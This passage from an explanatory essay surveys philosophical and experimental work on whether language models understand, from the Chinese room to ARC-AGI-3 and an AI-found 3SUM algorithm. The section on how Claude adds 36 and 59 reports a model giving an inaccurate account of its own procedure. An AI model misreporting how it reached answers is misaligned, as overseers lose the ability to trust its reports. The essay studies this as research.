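But these replies make the bear example less useful to their argument. If helping the islander is evidence of grasping meaning, current models have provided some of that evidence. If it isn't, the octopus's failure to help isn't evidence that it didn't grasp meaning, and the argument depends entirely on the three premises.

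Many models now also learn from images, and some control computers or robots. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning if its training connected language with something outside language, so their argument applies at most partly to these models. Searle's argument still applies, because he thinks a camera only supplies more symbols.

Millière and Buckner discuss a third position, on which images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing things in the world. On this view, representation depends on whether training has favoured certain internal states because they keep track of the world. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't obviously favour such states, but rewarding it for factually accurate answers might. If so, a model that has only dealt with text could represent bears, while a robot with the wrong kind of training might not.

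### The case for understanding in language models

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest view in the current debate, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans". Their argument is short:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that understands questions knows what the words mean. Anything that reliably answers them knows things, and so believes things. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals.
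3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They treat the first premise as a simple observation. When we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers "Paris." The obvious objection is that people are easily fooled, as ELIZA's users were. Block recalls that the secretary of ELIZA's inventor asked her boss to leave the room while she talked to the program, which had only about 200 lines of code.

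Cappelen and Dever answer that we have billions of real conversations in which ChatGPT writes programs, translates between languages and edits essays. They think this evidence far outweighs anyone's reaction to an imaginary octopus or a man in a room. They also reject the complaint that a language model is "just" autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is made of linen and cotton fibres, but it doesn't follow that it's just fibres and has no value.

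Critics of the second premise doubt that these states occur together in machines as they do in us. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that models have internal representations but hesitate to call them beliefs, because a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are inconsistent too. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that children have no minds.

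Bender and Koller start from a theory of what connects words with the world and conclude that a model's words lack that connection. Cappelen and Dever reason in the opposite direction, from the observation that ChatGPT can talk about Paris to the conclusion that it must have whatever connection this requires. They say we reason the same way about people, since we are far surer that people can talk about Paris than we are of any theory of reference. To the objection that ChatGPT has no body, they reply that it receives evidence through text as we do through our senses. When they told it that a marble drawn from a bag was small, and that the only small marble in the bag was blue, it lowered its confidence that the marble was red from 99.9% to zero.

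The first premise is the weak point. A conversation with Block's machine would provide the same observations for an hour, so observation alone can't show that a system isn't a table. We know that ChatGPT isn't one from facts about its size and how it works. Cappelen and Dever hold that the answers to their questions don't depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings. That seems too strong, even if they are right that strange imaginary cases shouldn't decide what we think of real systems.

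### Where the two sides disagree

Several writers take positions in between. Lederman and Mahowald, as Millière and Buckner describe them, compare a language model to a cultural technology like a library. On this view, its sentences have meaning because people wrote the text it learned from. This is harder to maintain when a model invents a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters, because nobody has used the name before. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may then credit the model with intentions, if that best explains its behaviour. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also accepts that the output has meaning, and criticises Cappelen and Dever for leaving some questions about it unexplored. On the sceptical side, Titus argues that a model's sensitivity to statistics explains its behaviour better than any grasp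 of meaning.

| | Does the output have meaning? | Does the model understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Only for the people who use it | No program is enough for that |
| Bender and Koller | Readers supply it | No, if the model learned only from form |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, inherited from human writers | It needn't, except perhaps to name new things |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes |

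They mostly agree about what the models can do but disagree about whether explaining how a model works can overturn the impression that it understands. Searle thinks it can. He would treat a robot that behaved like a person as having a mind until he found out that a program accounted for its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever think such an explanation is compatible with the claim that the model understands, just as learning about neurons doesn't make anyone stop believing that people think.

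Searle could answer that neurons have the right causal powers and programs don't, but that brings us back to his premise about formal rules. It seems more reasonable to say that only some explanations of how a system works should change our minds about whether it understands. If we learned that a system had looked up its answer in a table, we would have good reason to stop claiming that it understood the question. Learning only that it had multiplied a lot of numbers wouldn't be enough, because we still wouldn't know what the multiplications achieve.

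### Which cases are about solving tasks

The Chinese room argument is about meaning. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect that a program will fail at settling insurance claims or any other task.

The table of conversations thought experiment is about what we can infer from a machine's success. It matters to anyone who tests machines, because a small table is possible when the test is short or its questions are public. The octopus thought experiment combines a claim about meaning with a forecast about solving tasks, and only the forecast has turned out to be wrong.

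*Do Zombies Understand?* focuses on consciousness, which is not the main subject of the other three thought experiments. It imagines Z, a chatbot that outperforms people at every task but supposedly has no experiences. Some people would say that Z understands everything and others that it understands nothing. No further test could settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree that Z would pass. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book because they think it is too hard and that we can study beliefs and reasoning without it.

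## Experiments on whether models understand what they solve

In 2012, the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test that they thought a machine could pass only by understanding what it read. The test uses pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. One is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Most readers see at once that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader seems to need some knowledge of objects and containers.

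The three inventors knew that word association could reveal an answer. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is a bad puzzle because people associate "fast" with racecars regardless of the rest of the sentence. They expected careful writers to avoid such puzzles. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, the best language models got about 90% of the standard collection right.

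Part of this success came from shortcuts that the inventors had missed. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 new puzzles, called WinoGrande, and removed those that a program could answer from word statistics. The best models then scored between 59% and 79%, while people scored 94%. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both versions of a puzzle right. By that standard, models without extra training on such puzzles did no better than chance.

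GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, so most of that gap has closed. Davis and Morgenstern had conceded defeat the year before, in a paper with three colleagues, but did not conclude that machines now had common sense. A right answer is good evidence of understanding only if a model can't reach it by an easier method, and the inventors had misjudged which methods were easier. Later experiments have tried to rule out the easier methods, either by asking a model for more than an answer or by examining its internal workings.

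### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, could explain correctly how an ABAB rhyme scheme works. When researchers asked it to write text in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, then seemed to recognise that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such failures "potemkins", after the Potemkin villages, whose impressive fronts had nothing behind them.

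They begin by asking why anyone trusts exams. An exam asks only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, yet we usually infer that a student who does well understands it. They argue that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to expose the mistake.

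The argument can be set out like this:

1. People misunderstand a given concept in only a limited number of ways.
2. A good exam includes questions that catch each of these misunderstandings.
3. So a person who answers all the questions correctly understands the concept.
4. A machine might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and this misunderstanding might pass the exam.
5. So passing the exam shows that a machine understands only if its possible errors resemble ours.

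Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid uses of the concept. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. A machine has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept.

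The fifth step is slightly stronger than the argument needs. The exam could still be useful if a machine's errors were quite unlike ours, as long as it caught those errors too. But nobody has a list of the ways a language model can go wrong, so exam writers can't easily make sure that it would.

The researchers looked for potemkins using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The seven models they tested defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify an example as fitting the concept or not, produce an example of their own, or edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

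Models that had correctly defined a concept failed 40% of the time at producing examples of it and 40% of the time at editing them. When asked to classify examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published failure rate for classification is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would have a 100% failure rate.

The models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether its own text was an example. The paper doubles these error rates too. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, less than 2%. But consistent models didn't always use concepts correctly. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed at 52%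 of the editing tasks.

In a further test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its answers. Claude 3.5 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then did not accept its own answer. The researchers count every such disagreement as a failure to understand the concept, and so call the result a lower bound on such failures. But a model could also make a mistake in a long calculation while understanding the concept.

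The study's biggest weakness is its lack of human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to people who could define the concepts. Many students can define a sonnet but can't write one. Alison Hills's account of understanding requires a person to handle similar new cases, so by her account reciting a definition wouldn't prove that a student understands either.

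The researchers partly answer this by adding correct classifications to the keystone. Even then, the models did only modestly better on ten further questions. But if a model has to get all ten right, the standard is demanding. Someone who answers each question correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Some of the reasoning models had low rates of self-contradiction, so 2026 models, which usually reason before answering, probably contradict themselves less than GPT-4o did. But we can't infer from this how often they misapply concepts they can define. The argument about exams applies equally to newer models, because it depends on the kinds of errors a model makes rather than how many.

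### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to make Kepler's predictions would also learn Newton's law.

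A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict each next position of planets orbiting a sun from 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

Next they trained the network a little further, this time to predict the force on the planet at each moment. They reasoned that a network that already used Newton's law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn this. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

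In a larger version of the test, they used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², so the force grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all. When the researchers instead gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple prediction method, the program found Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

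This comparison is a little unfair, because the simple method received information that the network had to extract from the orbits. Some of that information can't be extracted, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, even though the force on it depends on its mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the true force at two moments of each test orbit in the training data. The masses don't change during an orbit, so the network only had to learn how the force varied with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and got a formula in which the force fell with distance, but in the wrong way.

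They found something similar in the board game Othello. After training on records of games, a transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. When they trained networks further to reproduce the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have kept track of as much of the board as they needed to predict moves.

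Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the published orbit network and found a likely reason for its failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate "word", so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and so couldn't calculate the distances it needed to use an inverse-square law.

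Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on the coordinates themselves. Small errors at first built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use:

- With 100 positions, a network represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.
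- With only two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

Newton's method needs only two positions, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and the law of gravity determines the rest of its path. Fitting an ellipse reliably takes more than two.

So the failure that Vafa and colleagues reported isn't a general limit on transformers. But the new experiment was easier in some ways, with one planet at a time, one interval between observations and a sun of constant strength. Liu and colleagues also had to know Newton's law already, because the network didn't output the law itself and they found the force by searching its internal numbers.

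Liu and colleagues regard only the network that represents forces as having the deeper understanding. But the ellipse network made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. An ellipse is a good model of an orbit, though a worse one for other questions, such as what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. They suspect that a network using forces would cope better with situations unlike its training, but they didn't test this.

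Neither orbit network was trained on physics books. Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models whose training data included many. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas behind them weren't Newton's law.

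Any of these models could have recited the law, so this looks like another gap between stating something and using it. However, a student might also fail to recognise a column of unlabelled numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. Repeating the test with current models, once with the numbers labelled as forces and once without, could help show whether they fail to recognise the law or fail to apply it.

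### A network that adds on a circle

A network's wrong answers can show that it lacks the right model, but researchers need to examine its internal computations to find out how it gets the right answers. The clearest early success was with a network that did only one kind of sum.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 is 7, because after 112 the numbers start again from 0. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest.

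At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and got nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

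Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by turning:

1. It represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole number of turns divided by 113.
2. It multiplies these values to get the angle of the sum, using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.
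4. It does this for several values of *w* and adds up the scores.

A full turn of the circle leads back to the same point, which accounts for starting again from 0. The network needs several values of *w* because no single value clearly separates the right answer from all the others. If *w* is one turn divided by 113, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score about 0.998, so they are hard to tell apart. If *w* is 41 times as large, the neighbours score about −0.65, but some answers further away score almost as well as the right one. Only the right answer scores highly for every *w*.

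Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network used this method. It failed when they removed the parts of its calculation that used these angles, and did slightly better when they removed the other parts.

Other researchers have repeated and extended the result. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) found related methods in networks trained on other mathematical operations. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed that modest changes to a network's design can lead it to use a different method, which they called the "Pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "Clock" above. Both kinds of network give the same answers, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which method a network used.

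Unlike the program with a multiplication table, the network has a general procedure, and it gets thousands of sums right that it never saw in training. But it can't use the procedure for anything except these sums, and it can't state the procedure, because it outputs only numbers. It would therefore fail Hills's requirement to explain a result in one's own words. It does much better on the view that understanding is having the right internal model, since its circle has the same structure as the arithmetic. Whether it understands addition depends on whether such a narrow ability is enough.

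### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can compare a language model's explanation of how it got an answer with what it actually did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, made this comparison using Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59 and traced the calculation.

The researchers found two main parallel paths. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other calculated only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

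Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned the two skills separately, with nothing to make them match. It learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, and it learned to do sums without writing out the steps because training rewarded correct answers but didn't show it how to reach them.

People who can do a task can usually describe how they do it and follow the rules they state, but these models didn't always. Claude can add and can state a procedure for adding, but the procedure it states isn't the one it used. The modular-addition network has a procedure but can't state any. The models that defined concepts they couldn't use were able to state a rule but didn't reliably follow it.

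Claude was wrong about how it had added 36 and 59, not about the arithmetic. Carrying the 1 is a good explanation of why the sum is 95, and Claude could follow those steps if it wrote them down. The accounts of understanding-why require someone to grasp why a result is correct, not to know how their own mind reached it. So the false report isn't good evidence that Claude fails to understand addition, though it is good evidence that we can't find out how a model works by asking it.

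People also misdescribe their own thinking. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

A more serious objection is to the tracing method. Anthropic's researchers traced a simplified copy of the model, which can leave things out, and they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Two studies of other models disagree about the details of how models do arithmetic, though neither found the school method. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three openly available language models arrange numbers on a spiral and add them by rotation, much like the modular-addition network. Nikankin and colleagues, cited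 by Vafa and colleagues, concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules.

Getting better at arithmetic wouldn't close this gap. A 2026 model could get every sum right and still say it used the school method each time, because a developer who rewards correct sums and convincing explanations isn't checking whether the explanations match how the model got its answers.

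### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to prevent shortcuts by giving every test-taker new problems. They follow François Chollet's idea that intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Chollet (2026) describes the games as avoiding language and outside knowledge, so training on internet text should help very little.

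ARC-AGI-3 leaves even the controls unexplained and scores players on how many actions they need compared with a human standard. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula as (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1 for each level. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine gets 1% for that level. Squaring the ratio makes trying actions at random a poor strategy.

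When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identified what an action had done but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

By December 2026, the best models had almost closed this gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives their scores with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Most models do much better with their own developers' software, which also preserves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The higher scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

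| Model | Standard software | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's human figure of 100% means that people solved every game, not that a typical person would score 100%. At launch, the standard for each game was the second-best result among ten first-time players, so most of the ten did worse. A player who finished every level but needed 40% more actions than the standard would score about 51%.

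In September, ARC Prize compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the people who completed each level, leaving out those who gave up. The model still needed, on average, about half as many actions per level as the median person in that group. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

The model's notes suggest how it did this. It wrote down where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next, in a shorthand it made up for the game. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. This is close to what Vafa and colleagues were looking for in the orbit network, a model of the situation that the system builds from a few observations and then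 uses. Here part of the world model is in the notes instead of the network's weights, just as a physicist's equations are often on paper.

Whether the developer's software makes the test too easy depends on what the software does. Earlier in the year, researchers wrote special software for one known game, and Claude Opus 4.6 used it to score 97.1% on that game but scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. That software contained human insight into the game, unlike software that only preserves a model's own reasoning. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The higher scores therefore seem the fairer comparison with people, though ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also succeed with the standard software.

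It's harder to rule out that developers trained their models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Claude Opus 5, which reached 30.2% in July, was developed after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. In one game with familiar mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

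Ning's result suggests that practice with the format explains some of Opus 5's gain. It can't explain everything, because practice with games in general doesn't reveal the rules of a new one, and later models have gone from 30% to nearly 100%. People who take the test may also have played plenty of video games. Running the same kind of check on the newest models would show how far their skill extends better than another high score would.

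Models can now also solve most of the older grid puzzles. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition solved 91.25% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while the previous year's winner solved 24.03%. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 that would require coming up with new ideas instead of discovering existing rules.

### Different mechanisms in one model

Researchers have found general procedures inside networks in some experiments, and shortcuts and contradictions in others. Beckmann and Queloz think both findings are right, because a single model contains many mechanisms and uses different ones for different tasks, or several at once. They think we should ask which mechanism produces a given answer, because it makes little sense to ask whether language models understand in general.

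They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds in language models:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. A model has one internal feature that responds to a bridge whether the text names it, describes it or shows a picture of it.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
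- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule, so that the model no longer has to memorise them.

The modular-addition network fits the description of principled understanding, since it replaced thousands of memorised sums with one procedure. Claude's addition is a mixture, combining a rough estimate with a small store of facts about last digits. This view also makes the potemkin results less puzzling. A model could define a sonnet with one mechanism and write one with another, and the two need not agree. Exams can test people's understanding because, in most people, learning a definition and learning to use it are more closely connected.

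A model might have a general procedure for a task and still answer a particular question with a shortcut, so finding the procedure isn't enough to make the model's answers trustworthy. Researchers have traced only a small share of what large models do, so for most answers nobody knows which mechanism the model used.

The experiments bear on different accounts of understanding:

| Experiment | Account it tests |
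|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Abilities, in particular responding correctly when one word changes |
| Potemkin understanding | Abilities, in particular using a concept as well as defining it |
| Orbits | The right internal model |
| Modular addition | The right internal model |
| Claude's addition | Neither account directly, since it tests knowledge of one's own procedure |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Abilities, in particular learning new rules, with the notes as evidence of a model |

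None of these experiments tests whether a model is conscious. Critics also say that models lack meaning, and some of the evidence in Beckmann and Queloz's paper bears on that. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

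Changing the feature changes what Claude says, so the feature does more than accompany mentions of the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz ask what else it would need to be *about* the bridge. One requirement is that it can be wrong, as a thought about the bridge can. They cite Mollo and Millière's argument that training makes this possible, because if training kept a feature for tracking one thing, the feature is in error when it responds to something else.

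John Searle could accept all the experimental findings and still reject this last step, because he would see the feature as one more symbol. But the feature responds to photographs as well as words, and it has this role because of how it tracks the bridge, so it isn't obvious what further connection a human concept has to the bridge.

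## Building and proving things without understanding them

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard at Caltech read: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* reports that synthetic biologists, who engineer living things, quote this more than any of his other remarks. The idea behind it connects the two questions about machines, because if making a thing proved that the maker understood it, a machine that built an AGI would have shown that it understood intelligence.

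The idea is much older than Feynman. The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico argued in 1710 that we can fully know only what we have made. He thought God understands nature because God made it, and people understand geometry because they made it. The physicist David Deutsch similarly says that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it.

### Two claims about making and understanding

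These principles involve two different claims:

1. Whoever understands a thing can make it.
2. Whoever makes a thing understands it.

Feynman's sentence is equivalent to the first claim, just as "whatever isn't a mammal isn't a dog" is equivalent to "every dog is a mammal". Deutsch's principle is a version of the first claim in which making means programming. Neither implies the second claim. Vico accepted both claims because he held that the true and the made are the same. Someone who says that a machine must understand intelligence because it built an AGI is relying on the second claim.

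The second claim is false if copying a file or having a child counts as making. Evolution also made minds without understanding anything. Work in synthetic biology counts against the claim too. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, and they didn't know what 149 of them did. They kept those genes because the cell died or grew badly without them.

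A defender could say that the researchers copied most of the cell from nature, and that real making means assembling parts whose purpose the maker knows. This definition makes the claim close to true by definition, since someone who knows what every part is for already understands much of the whole. But the claim then no longer applies to the people who build AI.

### How developers make AI they don't understand

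I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design an ultraintelligent machine. In a 2012 essay, Deutsch compared trying to create an AGI without first understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. Both were applying to AGI the claim that solving a task requires understanding it.

The systems that some people now call AGI were produced by training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a situation he considers almost unprecedented in the history of technology. In ordinary software, he explains, a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. But when an AI system summarises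 a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another. He compares developers to gardeners, who choose the species, water, light and trellis but can't predict the exact shape of the plant.

Researchers have learned some of what happens inside AI models. By 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The researchers had also traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which, together with "capital", activates "Austin". Building the model wasn't enough to understand it, so the researchers had to discover this by studying the finished model, much as biologists study a cell.

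Amodei adds that people understand many things, such as snowflakes and economies, in principle but not in detail. A physicist can explain why snowflakes have six sides but cannot predict the shape of a particular one. AI developers know which kinds of network, data and training algorithm produce intelligence, so perhaps they understand it in the same way. But unlike the physicist's principles, which explain the six sides, theirs mostly explain how to get better scores, not how a model reaches an answer. Amodei says that we understand a model's mechanisms poorly.

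A machine that built an AGI by training would be in the same position as its makers. It would have shown that it understood a lot about training, especially if it could predict what would happen to the model with half the data or a smaller network, but not that it understood intelligence. To test whether it did, testers could ask it questions about the finished AGI. For example, they could ask which abilities the AGI would lose if someone deleted a particular part, and then delete the part to check.

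### Understanding what one can't make

An astrophysicist can understand a star without being able to make one. She knows that gravity squeezes the gas until hydrogen nuclei fuse in the core, and that the heat this releases stops the star from collapsing. She can work out what would happen if the star were twice as heavy. But she can't make a star like the Sun, because she would need about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of gas.

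Being able to make a star has almost nothing to do with understanding it. She could make one only if she had the opportunity, which would take a large, cold enough cloud of gas. Someone who knew no physics could also make one with that cloud, because it would collapse into stars by itself.

Deutsch's principle fits this case better, because the astrophysicist could write a program that calculates how bright the star will be and how long it will last. Writing a program is also a good way to find gaps in one's understanding, because a computer needs every step. But the principle works only if the programmer writes the steps herself. A developer can train a network to recognise cats and still have no idea how to write rules for recognising them.

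McGill Library's *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved* takes its title from another line on Feynman's blackboard. Together, the two lines suggest that by "create" Feynman meant working out a result for oneself instead of taking it from a book. He may not have been thinking of stars or cells. The first claim is much more plausible on this reading, and mathematics is the best place to test it, because making a proof requires no special materials.

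### What proofs are for

William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". Tao (2026) quotes this in *Mathematics in the age of AI* and argues that solving a problem has five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. Mathematicians used to give most of the credit for finding the proof, which did little harm while the later stages usually followed.

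For most of history, the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, so whoever checked it also learned something about why the result was true. Software can now check a proof without anyone following its reasoning. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People still have to check that the statement at the top of the file is the one they wanted to prove.

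The kernel can confirm a theorem about prime numbers, but nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. So we can ask three separate questions about a result: whether someone has proved it, whether people understand why it is true, and whether the machine that found the proof understands it. Three results from 2026 show how much the answers can differ.

### A faster algorithm that experts could explain

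The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −7, 1, 4, 6 the answer is yes, because −7 + 1 + 6 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, so a list ten times as long takes about 100 times as many steps. For decades nobody could reduce the exponent below 2, and computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that it was impossible. They then used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too.

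*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent is 1.9992. Claude found the central idea. An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic schemes that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input.

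Anthropic gave the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, experts on such problems. They worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it, with some help from Claude. They replaced one part of the argument with results already in the literature and derived a new version that can answer questions it isn't given in advance.

Their explanation starts from a known way of turning 3SUM into a problem about multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) when only some entries of the product are wanted. Each entry is a sum p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, where the p's come from a row of one matrix and the q's from a column of the other. Fast methods calculate every entry. The new algorithm takes a fast method from 1982 and leaves out the operations used only for the unwanted entries.

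Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, soon published a shorter proof with weaker exponents. It shows clearly where the saving comes from. Suppose we want p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Let p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and choose any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Then:

1. For each *j* from 1 to 3, calculate (x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ. This equals (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ.
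2. Add up the three results and subtract (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃), which cancels the terms with yⱼ.
3. The terms x₁qⱼ add up to zero because the three *q*s do. Only p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ is left.

This takes seven multiplications instead of two, but we can choose the *x*s and *y*s so that six of the seven products can be reused for many entries. If each of the six serves *k* entries, calculating all the entries takes an average of 1 + 6/*k* multiplications per entry, or 1.06 when *k* is 100. The algorithm repeats this with blocks of numbers in place of single numbers, so the saving grows.

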